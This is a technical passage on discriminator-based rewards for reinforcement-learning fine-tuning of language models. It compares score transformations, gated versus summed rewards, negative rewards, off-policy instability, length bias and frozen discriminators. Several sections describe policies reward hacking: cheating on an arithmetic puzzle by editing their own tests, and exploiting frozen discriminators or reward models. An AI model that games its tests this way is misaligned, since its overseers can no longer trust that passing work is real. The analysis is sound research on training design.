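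The transformations also produce advantages of different sizes. In a group of ten samples with nine As and one B, the B gets an advantage of 1.98 under the log-odds, 1.21 under the softplus, 1.34 under the square root and 0.43 under $D$. A developer who replaces the log-odds with $D$ and changes nothing else therefore shrinks the update by a factor of more than four. Standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove this difference, because with only two distinct rewards in the group, the advantages are 3 for the B and −0.33 for each A under every transformation. VARL omits the division, so the choice of transformation affects the size of its updates.

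The shape of the function matters when density ratios vary widely. If people use a style C in 1% of stories and the policy uses it in 0.01%, the ratio is 100. The square root gives C a reward of 10, about four and a half times the reward for B, while $D$ gives C 0.99, hardly more than the 0.833 for B. The square root therefore pulls the policy much harder towards human styles it has almost lost, but it also makes updates noisier, because the policy produces C only once in 10,000 samples and the reward jumps when it does. When the policy is already close to the demonstrations, the choice of function hardly matters apart from scale. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) note in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that all divergences of this family agree, up to a constant factor, when the two distributions nearly match.

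### What a policy step climbs

The averages above assume that the discriminator readjusts as soon as the policy changes, but in training $D$ stays fixed during each policy step. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) makes this point about image generators, where gradient descent on the generator minimises the generator's own loss, which need not be the divergence the designers intended.

For the reward $D$ the distinction changes the answer. The calculation that follows is not in Damani and colleagues' paper, and it leaves the pass-or-fail check aside. With the discriminator fixed, a small increase in $\pi(y)$ changes the expected reward at the rate $D(y) = \rho(y)/(\rho(y)+\pi(y))$. The quantity that has this derivative is

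$$\sum_y \rho(y) \log\big(\rho(y) + \pi(y)\big)$$

and this is what the policy climbs. The Le Cam expression, $\sum_y \rho\pi/(\rho+\pi)$, has a different derivative, $\rho^2/(\rho+\pi)^2$, which is $D^2$. A developer who wanted to climb the Le Cam expression would have to use $D^2$ as the reward. In the two-style example that would be 0.13 for A and 0.69 for B.

Both quantities peak when $\pi$ equals $\rho$. The sum of $\rho \log(\rho+\pi)$ is a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, m)$, and both this KL divergence and the Le Cam divergence are zero only at that point. So the name "Le Cam" correctly describes the average reward and identifies the right optimum, but it doesn't describe the direction of each step towards it. Shannon and colleagues' general rule for matching a generator's loss to a divergence also leads to $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, m)$.

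Similar algebra for the other rewards resolves an apparent disagreement about the softplus reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists it under the full Jensen-Shannon divergence, while Damani and colleagues call it one-sided. Its average contains one side of the divergence, but a step with $D$ held fixed follows the gradient of the full divergence. For the log-odds and square-root rewards, the average reward and the gradient correspond to the same divergence, up to a constant factor.

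Shannon and colleagues tested the theory on a small generative network whose parameters were simple enough to track. The network converged to the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence when trained on the original generator loss, which corresponds to the softplus reward. Training it to raise $\log D$, the more usual choice for images, led instead to the minimum of $\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \rho)$. Some imitation methods also use $\log D$, which is never positive, as a reward.

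A reward with the right average can still move the policy in the wrong direction. Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed $-u\log u$, which averages to $-\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi)$, the negative forward KL divergence. In the two-style example it gives 0.33 for A and −8.05 for B, so a policy step with $D$ held fixed would make the overused style A even more common. According to Chirra and colleagues, Ghasemipour and colleagues argued that this reward leads the policy to spread out gradually until it covers the demonstrations. When Chirra and colleagues tried it on two suites of simulated control tasks and simple video games, it did badly on both. They attributed this to its steep, unbounded penalties, but the direction of the policy step may also have contributed.

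### Is a bounded reward enough?

Chirra and colleagues also provide the only direct test of $D$ as a reward among these studies, though on a game and not on language. They had a language model propose 200 reward functions, trained a policy with each on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and kept the function whose policy behaved most like the expert. With $t$ for the log-odds, the winner was

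$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(t)\,\big(\tanh(t) + 1\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so $\sigma(t)$ is $D$. Like $D$, it lies between 0 and 1. It is much stricter with outputs that look unlike the demonstrations: in the two-style example it pays 0.08 for A and 0.80 for B, a ratio of more than nine, where $D$ has a ratio of 2.3.

They then tested the two factors separately. The combined function did best, followed by the tanh part and then $D$. They think $D$ did worst because it is too flat and still rewards nearly random behaviour, which adds noise. The comparison favours the combined function because it used the same game as the search that found it. The combined function also beat the softplus reward on average in other games and in control tasks, but those results don't include $D$.

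The case for a stricter function is weaker in VARL. Its language model starts from a pretrained checkpoint and so rarely behaves at random, and its verifier removes most bad outputs before the discriminator's score counts. Still, the result shows that a reward isn't necessarily the best one just because it is bounded, and a developer who finds $D$ too lenient could try $D^2$.

### The gated reward splits into two factors

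VARL pays $g(D)$ for outputs that pass the verifier and nothing for the rest. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. The pass rate on a prompt is

$$\alpha = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)$$

and among passing outputs the policy's distribution is $\pi_{\text{pass}}(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)/\alpha$. Substituting this into the expected reward gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)\, g(D) = \alpha \sum_y \pi_{\text{pass}}(y \mid x)\, g(D)$$

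The expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average similarity score of the passing outputs. Damani and colleagues write the average as one over all of the policy's outputs, which is exact only if passing and failing outputs have the same mix of features.

Averaging similarity over all programs instead of only the passing ones can change the expected reward substantially. In the earlier bug-fixing illustration, half of the policy's programs pass. Small edits make up 20% of the passing programs and all of the failing ones, and the discriminator gives small edits 0.82 and rewrites 0.11. With $D$ as the reward, the similarity among passing programs is 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.25, and the expected reward is half of that, about 0.13. Averaging over all programs would give a similarity of 0.54 and an expected reward of 0.27, because it would count failed small edits, which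 earn nothing. The formula fits the way VARL trains its discriminator, since a discriminator trained only on passing samples estimates the ratio of $\rho$ to $\pi_{\text{pass}}$.

When all eight samples for a prompt pass, a plain pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO no signal, but the gated reward, which multiplies that reward by the discriminator's score, still ranks the samples by how human they look. When all eight fail, every gated reward is zero, so the discriminator's score has no effect.

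A less welcome effect is that the discriminator's score also scales the signal for correctness. If two of eight samples pass the tests and both have $D = 0.5$, each has an advantage of 0.375. If the discriminator has become so good that both have $D = 0.02$, each has an advantage of only 0.015, and the policy learns almost nothing about passing the tests.

### Adding the rewards instead

An alternative to the product is a sum, $c(x,y) + g(D)$. Damani and colleagues tried both on bug fixing and on the arithmetic puzzle, in which the model can edit its own tests. On bug fixing the two gave similar results. Edits closer to the original program look more human, so the discriminator's score rises with each small improvement, and the reward reflects this equally well under a sum or a product. On the puzzle the choice made a substantial difference, because an answer that cheats keeps its full point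 for passing under the sum, even when the discriminator gives it a low score, whereas its reward falls towards zero under the product.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that one genuine attempt in five passes, that every cheat passes, and that one demonstration in ten cheats, as in the puzzle's data. Take an ideal discriminator trained on passing outputs. The policy stops shifting when cheating and trying earn the same on average:

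| | Share of answers that cheat at balance | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for a genuine attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 64% | 1 + 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.9 |
| Product | 24% | 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.7 |

VARL's real policy cheated far less than 24% of the time, so only the comparison between the rows means much.

Damani and colleagues describe the product as putting correctness first. That is true of single outputs, since no failing output can earn more than a passing one, but over a whole policy the product can give up more correctness than the sum for the sake of resemblance. If people use styles A and B equally, as before, and attempts pass 90% of the time in style A and 50% in style B, a policy trained only to pass would always choose A. By the same kind of calculation as before, a policy trained on the sum would choose A 76% of the time and pass 80% of the time, while one trained on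 the product would choose A 67% of the time and pass 77% of the time.

Both examples arise because, under a product, the discriminator's score alone determines the reward for an output that passes. This gives the discriminator more influence than it has in an equally weighted sum. That helps when the verifier is easy to fool, because passing is then weak evidence of success, but it may reduce accuracy somewhat when the verifier is reliable. A sum lets developers set the trade-off between passing and the discriminator's score with a weight, which they then have to tune. The product has no such weight, which Damani and colleagues count as an advantage, but the choice of $g$ still sets the trade-off implicitly.

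Multiplying the task reward by the discriminator's score $D$ also requires that the task reward is never negative. If two outputs both have a task reward of −0.5, the one with $D = 0.8$ gets −0.4 and the one with $D = 0.2$ gets −0.1, so the less human-like output gets the higher reward.

### Weights in GAPT's sum

GAPT's task reward includes penalties, so it couldn't simply go into a product. Wu and colleagues add three terms with equal weight:

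$$R = R_{\text{coh}} + R_{\text{rules}} + R_{\text{adv}}$$

$R_{\text{coh}}$ is the average score from several learned models that rate how well the chords fit the melody. $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the discriminator reward. $R_{\text{rules}}$ penalises output in an invalid format, too much silence while the melody is playing, stopping before the melody does, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

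They then changed the weights one at a time. The table uses the same measures of harmony and diversity as before.

| Change to the reward | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Coherence doubled | 0.494 | 26.7 | 0.476 | 11.6 |
| Rule penalties doubled | 0.475 | 25.7 | 0.458 | 10.6 |
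| Discriminator doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 | 0.449 | 11.2 |
| Only the invalid-format penalty kept | 0.488 | 25.1 | 0.461 | 10.4 |
| All rule penalties removed | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Each altered version has a single reported result. Doubling the coherence term had no detectable effect, judging by the equal-weight version's spread across training seeds. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony on the test set by 0.041, which is probably a real loss, and left it below the 0.476 that the model reaches without a discriminator. It also didn't increase diversity. Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy optimised for the discriminator's score at the expense of the melody, which is plausible because the discriminator doesn't receive the melody as input. A larger discriminator weight may therefore not help a developer whose outputs are still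 too uniform.

A valid sequence marks the start of each chord with an onset token and then repeats a hold token until the chord changes. Without the rule penalties, the policy stopped following this pattern and produced sequences that weren't usable as chords, while still receiving the other rewards. Restoring only the penalty for invalid format brought valid chords back, though diversity on the unseen dataset stayed lower than with all four penalties.

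The discriminator's failure to prevent this is surprising, since no training piece contains such sequences and they ought to be easy to recognise. The form of the reward may explain it. The term $-\log(1-D)$ can't go below zero, so adding it to the other rewards can give a sequence a bonus but never a penalty. That bonus is about 0.69 when $D$ is ½. If the coherence models overrate a malformed sequence by more than the bonus it loses, it gets a higher total reward than a well-formed one. Wu and colleagues don't report the discriminator's scores for these sequences, so the discriminator may instead have failed to give them low scores. In either case, a format rule that a few lines of code can check belongs in the task reward.

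## Why negative rewards can destabilise training

The log-odds reward is negative whenever $D$ is below ½, so in GAPT's sum it might have penalised the malformed chord sequences. In a gated reward like VARL's, negative values can train the policy to fail its tests.

An output with a positive reward can still have a negative advantage. If eight programs all pass, seven with $D = 0.5$ and one with $D = 0.3$, using $D$ as the reward gives the last one an advantage of −0.175, and the update makes a correct program less likely. Choosing a positive reward therefore affects which outputs training makes less likely, and how strongly, but doesn't prevent such updates.

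### When failing earns more than passing

Suppose four of eight bug fixes pass their tests. The discriminator scores each of those four at $D = 0.2$, and the gate gives the four that fail a reward of zero.

| Score used | Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure | Group mean | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.386 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | +0.693 |
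| $D$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

With the log-odds, the update makes the broken programs more likely and the working ones less likely.

The baseline doesn't correct this, because it cancels only changes that apply equally to every reward. If a developer adds 10 to all eight rewards, the mean also rises by 10 and every advantage stays the same. But the gate multiplies the score by 1 for passes and by 0 for failures, so the −1.386 reaches only the passes, which are half of the group. Subtracting the mean still leaves the passes 1.386 below the failures, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives passes an advantage of −1 and failures +1.

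Adding a constant before the gate does help, because only the passes then receive it. Clipping the log-odds below at −3 and adding 3 gives each pass in the example a reward of 1.614 and an advantage of +0.807.

Scores as low as 0.2 needn't be rare. A discriminator that correctly classifies 80% of the policy's passing outputs gives four in five of them a $D$ below ½, and so a negative log-odds reward. With an ideal discriminator, the expected gated reward becomes

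$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pass}} \,\|\, \rho)$$

where $\alpha$ is the pass rate. The highest possible value is zero. A policy can reach it by making its passing outputs match the demonstrations exactly, or by failing every test, which is much easier. Once everything fails, every advantage is zero and the reward can't lead the policy back.

Damani and colleagues point out this risk but report no run with the log-odds, so we don't know how quickly a real policy would drift towards failure.

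The problem arises only when a gate is combined with a negative score. If the rewards are summed instead, the discriminator also scores failures. A pass with $D = 0.2$ then gets 1 − 1.386 = −0.386 and a failure with the same $D$ gets −1.386, so the pass still earns 1 more.

Using $D$ in the product removes the reversal, but a pass can still have a negative advantage. If the four passes have $D$ values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the group mean is 0.34 and the last pass has an advantage of −0.29, only slightly better than the failures' −0.34.

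### One extreme score can swamp a group

The log-odds can also produce very large rewards. Take eight programs that all pass, one of which the discriminator confidently classifies as the policy's.

| $D$ | Advantage with log-odds | Advantage with $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −8.11 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | +0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 (two programs) | +1.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 (two programs) | +1.51 | +0.15 |
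| 0.7 | +1.95 | +0.25 |

With the log-odds as the reward, the outlier lowers the mean so much that all seven other programs get a positive advantage, even the one with $D = 0.3$. The outlier accounts for half of the sum of the advantages' absolute values. With $D$ as the reward, the outlier still has the largest advantage in absolute value, but the less human-looking programs among the other seven also get negative advantages.

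Such extreme scores carry little information. The log-odds drops by 2.3 when $D$ falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, as much as when it falls from 0.91 to 0.5. A classifier trained on some 20,000 demonstrations has little basis for distinguishing one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand, which means much of the first drop is noise.

The variance of the rewards shows why large negative rewards are more dangerous than large positive ones. With an ideal discriminator, the density ratio $u = \rho/\pi$ averages at most 1 over the policy's outputs, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y)$ can't exceed $\sum_y \rho(y) = 1$. The square of the square-root reward is $u$, so the variance of that reward is at most 1. The softplus reward is never larger than the square-root reward, so its variance is also at most 1, and the variance of $D$ is at most ¼. The variance of the log-odds reward has no limit, because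 an output that the policy sometimes writes and people never write has $u = 0$ and a reward of minus infinity.

A real discriminator can also be overconfident and give scores that are too high, and then the limit of 1 no longer holds. If it gives one output $D = 0.9999$ and the other seven 0.5, the square-root rewards are 100 and 1. The advantages are then +86.6 and −12.4, so a single overrated output makes training push strongly against seven ordinary ones, even though no reward was negative.

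Some standard safeguards give only limited protection. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation keeps them below 2.7 in magnitude for a group of eight, but the other seven programs in the table above would still have positive advantages. GRPO's usual clipping limits how far the policy can move when each batch is used for several updates, but Damani and colleagues use each batch for only one update, so the limit never takes effect. Clipping the gradient shortens the step without changing its direction.

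### Where the probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one output, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount. For example, suppose a policy has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one adjustable score (a logit) for each. Training samples the second output and gives it a reward $r$ with no baseline. At step size 1, the policy gradient changes the logit of the sampled output $y$ by $r\,(1 - \pi(y))$ and the logit of every other output $y'$ by $-r\,\pi(y')$. With $r = -1$, the three logits change by +0.6, −0.7 and +0.1.

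| | First output | Second output (sampled) | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After a reward of −1 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| After a reward of +1 instead | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The first output gains probability because it was already the most likely, whether or not it is good. The third becomes less likely even though training never sampled it. If the third is the only correct answer, this step made the policy worse. A positive reward, by contrast, moves probability to an output that training has scored.

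A single sample makes negative rewards look worse than they are on average. Suppose the first two outputs are wrong and earn −1 each, and the third is right and earns 0. Averaged over what the policy would sample, the logits change by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, so only the correct output's logit rises, even though its reward is 0. This happens because the policy samples the first output most often, so training penalises it most often. The damage in the table comes from sampling noise, most of which averages out in a large batch.

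Subtracting the group mean also helps, because it makes the advantages in a group add up to zero. In this simple policy, the terms in $\pi(y')$ then cancel and the logits of unsampled outputs don't move. The probability taken from below-average samples goes mainly to above-average samples in the same group. *ASymPO* (2026) describes this zero-sum property as the intended stabilising signal. It attributes some instability in asynchronous training, where samples come from older copies of the policy, to positive and negative samples entering the loss at different scales, which breaks the cancellation.

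A language model's outputs share weights, so penalising one text also changes the probabilities of similar texts. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that GRPO often lowered the likelihood of correct answers in models that use tools. This is more likely when the policy gives a wrong answer a low probability, which enlarges that answer's gradient, and when the policy's internal representation of the wrong answer is close to that of a correct one. These decreases in likelihood compound until training becomes unstable.

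VARL's bug fixing could easily meet the second condition. The discriminator favours small edits, so a failing program and a passing one may differ by only a few tokens. Damani and colleagues don't report whether their passing programs lost likelihood in this way.

Dropping negative responses would remove the interference. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares GRPO with a version that ignores all of them. For most questions, the model's confidence in its correct responses rose significantly more without the negative responses. But the comparison re-evaluates the same responses the model trained on, so it measures how well the update fits them and not accuracy on new questions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* recommends reducing the influence of particular harmful tokens within negative responses rather than discarding the responses.

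The failures most similar to correct answers may also be the most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near-miss errors give a much stronger learning signal than random ones, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Training on failures alone

The best evidence in favour of negative rewards comes from mathematics. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on 7,500 problems with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one version, they updated the model only on its wrong answers. That version used no baseline, because subtracting the mean from a batch in which every reward is −1 would make every reward zero. The set-up therefore matches the three-output example. The table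 gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 6.1 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 11.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 10.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 |
| Both, with right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 10.6 |

Training with penalties alone achieved almost all of GRPO's gain, and the model kept more of its original diversity than when it trained on correct answers. The model generated the samples itself, but each batch was used for more than one update, so the later updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model.

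Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the mechanism from the three-output example, applied to single tokens. Penalising a token moves its probability mostly to tokens that were already likely, and in a model with strong mathematical training, those are often a better step. The penalty also does little damage to ordinary language. If a wrong answer contains a token with probability 0.99, the formula above lowers its logit by only 0.01. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates against that mistake also stop.

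Whether a negative reward helps therefore depends on whether the most likely alternative to the penalised output is a good one. The untrained model already solved 63% of the MATH problems at the first attempt, so the alternative was probably good. But if a policy has started to cheat in most of its outputs, the most likely alternative to a failed honest attempt is a cheat.

The experiment has other limits. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, though not when right answers were included at one-tenth weight. Nearly all of the work used Qwen models, and every reward was +1 or −1. With those two values, subtracting the mean never changes a sample's sign. A discriminator's scores are continuous, so the same program can have a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group. Zhu and colleagues leave continuous rewards as an open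 question. Their result is therefore good support for penalising programs that fail their tests, but weaker support for penalising passing programs that look slightly less human than the rest.

### Old samples

Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another source. Negative rewards are much more dangerous off-policy. In the three-output example, suppose training repeats the penalty on the second output without drawing a new sample. The second step takes the probabilities to 0.93, 0.02 and 0.05. Every further step lowers the second logit by nearly 1. This wouldn't happen on-policy, because the policy would hardly ever sample the second output again.

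Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, state the problem in general form. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the samples and rewards are +1 or −1, the plain policy gradient maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The second sum has no lower limit, so the policy can keep raising the objective indefinitely by driving the probability of a single wrong answer towards zero. In a test of this, Llama 3 8B was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using 16 answers per problem that the model had written before training began. Without a KL penalty or a baseline, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's answers were degenerate.

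TOPR gives right answers full weight and multiplies each wrong answer's update by $\pi/\mu$, capped at 1. If a wrong answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 under $\mu$ to 0.03 under $\pi$, its penalty shrinks to a tenth. Training with TOPR stayed stable and reached substantially higher accuracy than training on right answers alone.

TOPR in fact worked best when wrong answers dominated. A baseline $c$ gives right answers a weight of $1 - c$ and wrong answers a weight of $1 + c$. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the effective share becomes

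$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

Accuracy peaked when $\tilde{p}$ was between 10% and 20%. With half of the answers right, a baseline of 0.7 gives 15%.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend moving the baseline the other way. They prove that an off-policy update improves the policy when the baseline is at or below the expected reward. They conclude that off-policy training should favour positive rewards, while on-policy training can safely use both positive and negative ones. The two recommendations are compatible if it is TOPR's shrinking weights that make a large share of failures safe to train on. Asymmetric REINFORCE has no such weights, so it has to limit the penalties through the baseline.

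Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ is the same as adding a second kind of training. For $K$ samples with mean reward $\bar r$, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\log \pi(y_i) \;-\; \frac{\delta}{K}\sum_i \log \pi(y_i)$$

The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on all the samples, right or wrong, and it keeps the policy near the older version that generated them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the method this way. When the samples come from the current policy, this term averages to zero, so shifting the baseline changes only the noise in the gradient.

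*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO in off-policy training on seven maths tests. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4%, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four tests, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), and lower on the other three, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

VARL as published avoids the off-policy problem because Damani and colleagues use each batch for one update and then discard it. The problem returns if a developer reuses batches to save computing time, or generates samples on separate machines that run an older copy of the model.

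### Length

Rewards that accumulate over an output can change its length. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this effect in simulated control, where a discriminator scores every step and the scores add up until the episode ends. The policy learns to prolong the episode if all scores are positive, because each extra step adds reward, and to end it early if they are all negative.

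Their example is a small maze. The expert goes from room 1 to room 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from room 1 to room 2, back to room 1, to room 2 again, and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives $D = 0.5$ for the move from room 1 to room 2, which makes up half of the moves in each route. It gives ⅔ for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. Under the softplus reward, $-\log(1-D)$, the rewards for those moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the total is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The discriminator correctly gives no reward for the backward move, but the detour still has the higher total because the policy collects 0.69 twice.

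The reward's sign alone can produce behaviour that looks like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A constant positive reward was enough because the task rewards staying upright for longer. On a robot-arm task that required reaching a block quickly, the same reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

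The log-odds can take either sign, but early in training they are mostly negative because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy. Policies therefore often learned to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by having the discriminator also score the state after the episode ends, which would otherwise earn zero. Stopping then earns a high score only if the expert would have stopped there too.

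Suppose a developer rewards each sentence of a story separately and adds up the rewards, and every sentence has $D = 0.4$. With the softplus reward, ten sentences earn 5.1 and twenty earn 10.2, so the policy learns to write more. With the log-odds reward, they earn −4.1 and −8.1, so it learns to write less. A single score of 0.4 for the whole story would earn the same reward at either length, and VARL uses a single score. *Back to Basics* (2024) makes the related argument that a language model's whole output should be treated as one action because its reward only arrives at the end.

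A single score removes the bias only under some conditions:

- **No discounting.** With a discount of 0.1% per token, a final reward of +1 is worth 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000, which favours short outputs. A final reward of −1 favours long ones.
- **No division by length.** Le Roux and colleagues divide each output's loss by its number of tokens. An advantage of −1 then puts a push of −0.01 on each token of a 100-token failure and −0.001 on each token of a 1,000-token failure, so long failures get off lightly.
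- **A discriminator that doesn't rely on length.** VARL's stories swung in length when the discriminator read the raw text, even though it gave one score per story.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate falls while the average gated reward rises towards zero | Passing outputs earn negative rewards | Use a score that is never negative, or add a constant before the gate |
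| A few prompts supply most of the gradient, and their groups contain a $D$ near 0 or 1 | The reward has no limit | Use $D$, or limit the log-odds to a fixed range |
| Passing outputs become less likely after updates that gave them positive advantages | Similar failing outputs interfere | Give failures less weight, or only the tokens that do the harm |
| Outputs turn to gibberish after several updates on the same samples | Penalties on old samples | Draw new samples, weight failures as TOPR does, or lower the baseline |
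| Length drifts steadily while task performance stays flat | Scores add up over the output, or the loss depends on length | Give one undiscounted score per output, and stop dividing by length |

Label smoothing with targets of 0.95 and 0.05 also keeps an ideal discriminator's log-odds between −2.94 and 2.94. This limits outliers, but the log-odds can still be negative, so a gated log-odds reward would still penalise passing programs with $D$ below ½.

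Giving failures less weight is safer than removing them. In the TOPR experiments, training only on correct answers lowered accuracy, and VARL relies on the failures in a mixed group to distinguish a program that works from one that only looks human-written.

A positive, bounded reward may not be enough to keep training stable. In their story task, Damani and colleagues used $D$ as the discriminator's reward, trained on-policy and gave each story a single score. They still added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 because Llama models did not train stably without one.

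## Why a fixed discriminator is exploited and how to keep it current

The simplest way to use a discriminator is to train it once, on demonstrations and samples from the starting policy, and then freeze it. The reward function then stays fixed throughout reinforcement learning, so training takes less compute and is easier to debug. But a policy can exploit a frozen discriminator in two ways, one of which works even if the discriminator was perfect when the developer froze it.

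### The ratio goes stale

In the two-style example, people use styles A and B equally, while the policy writes in A 90% of the time. An ideal discriminator scores A at 0.357 and B at 0.833. If the developer freezes this discriminator and uses its score $D$ as the reward, the policy raises its average reward each time it switches an output from A to B. Training therefore pushes the policy past the even split until it writes only in B and receives 0.833. A policy that matched people perfectly would receive only 0.5 from an up-to-date discriminator.

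Retraining the discriminator at that point corrects the scores. B now makes up half of the human outputs and all of the policy's, so its score falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.333. The score for A rises to 1, because only people still write in it.

A frozen discriminator is a fixed per-output reward, so it encourages mode collapse just as the judge that gave storms higher scores did. The policy that maximises this reward produces only the kind of output that had the highest density ratio when the discriminator was frozen. In the lighthouse example, that optimal policy would write only ghost stories, which scored 0.95 because the policy being trained had almost stopped writing them.

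In theory, a KL penalty can prevent this. Suppose the reward is the log-odds, the penalty's coefficient is 1, and the reference model is the policy that supplied the discriminator's training samples. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\log(\rho(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))} = \rho(y)$$

which is the human distribution. In the example, 0.9 × 0.556 and 0.1 × 5 both give 0.5. But developers often use much smaller coefficients, such as the 0.001 in VARL's story task, and the result holds only if the discriminator's ratio is accurate for every output the policy might produce.

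### Outputs that the classifier has never seen

Training determines $D$ only for outputs that resemble the training examples. If neither people nor the starting policy ever write a certain kind of text, then $\rho$ and $\pi$ are both zero for it, and the score the network gives it does not affect the loss. The network still scores such text by extrapolating from its training examples.

Suppose the rail company's technicians abbreviate two or three words in each report and the starting policy abbreviates none. The discriminator may learn that abbreviations indicate a human report. No training example abbreviates every word, so the discriminator might score a fully abbreviated report at 0.99. The policy can learn to write such reports gradually, because each additional abbreviation slightly increases the reward.

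Retraining the discriminator corrects this particular error. Once the policy writes heavily abbreviated reports, they enter the discriminator's training data as policy samples. Technicians never write that way, so the discriminator's score for these reports falls towards zero.

A developer can often tell the two failures apart by reading the outputs. A stale ratio leads to texts that people write, but in the wrong proportions, while bad extrapolation leads to texts that nobody would write. More demonstrations or a better classifier can reduce extrapolation errors but can't keep a frozen ratio up to date.

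### Evidence from frozen rewards

The standard measurements of this problem come from reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran their experiments on GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, froze them, and trained policies against them.

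The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the outputs worse. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which puts the peak later and higher. More training data also helped. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy, and acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that optimise the policy directly, without a reward model.

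These curves measure extrapolation error but not staleness. Even a perfect discriminator would become outdated as the policy changed, because its correct score for an output depends on how often the policy writes that output. A perfect reward model wouldn't have this problem, since the true score it predicts stays the same throughout training. The reward models were also trained only on samples from the original policy. A co-trained discriminator keeps receiving new samples as the policy changes, so it should be harder to over-optimise, with a smaller $\beta$. That wouldn't necessarily prevent mode collapse, which can occur without any scoring error.

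Chi and colleagues compared frozen and co-trained discriminators in GAD, which trains a small chat model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the chat model for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, much longer than GPT-5-Chat's usual answers. With the co-trained discriminator, answer length did not grow this way through the end of training, about 2,400 steps including the warm-up.

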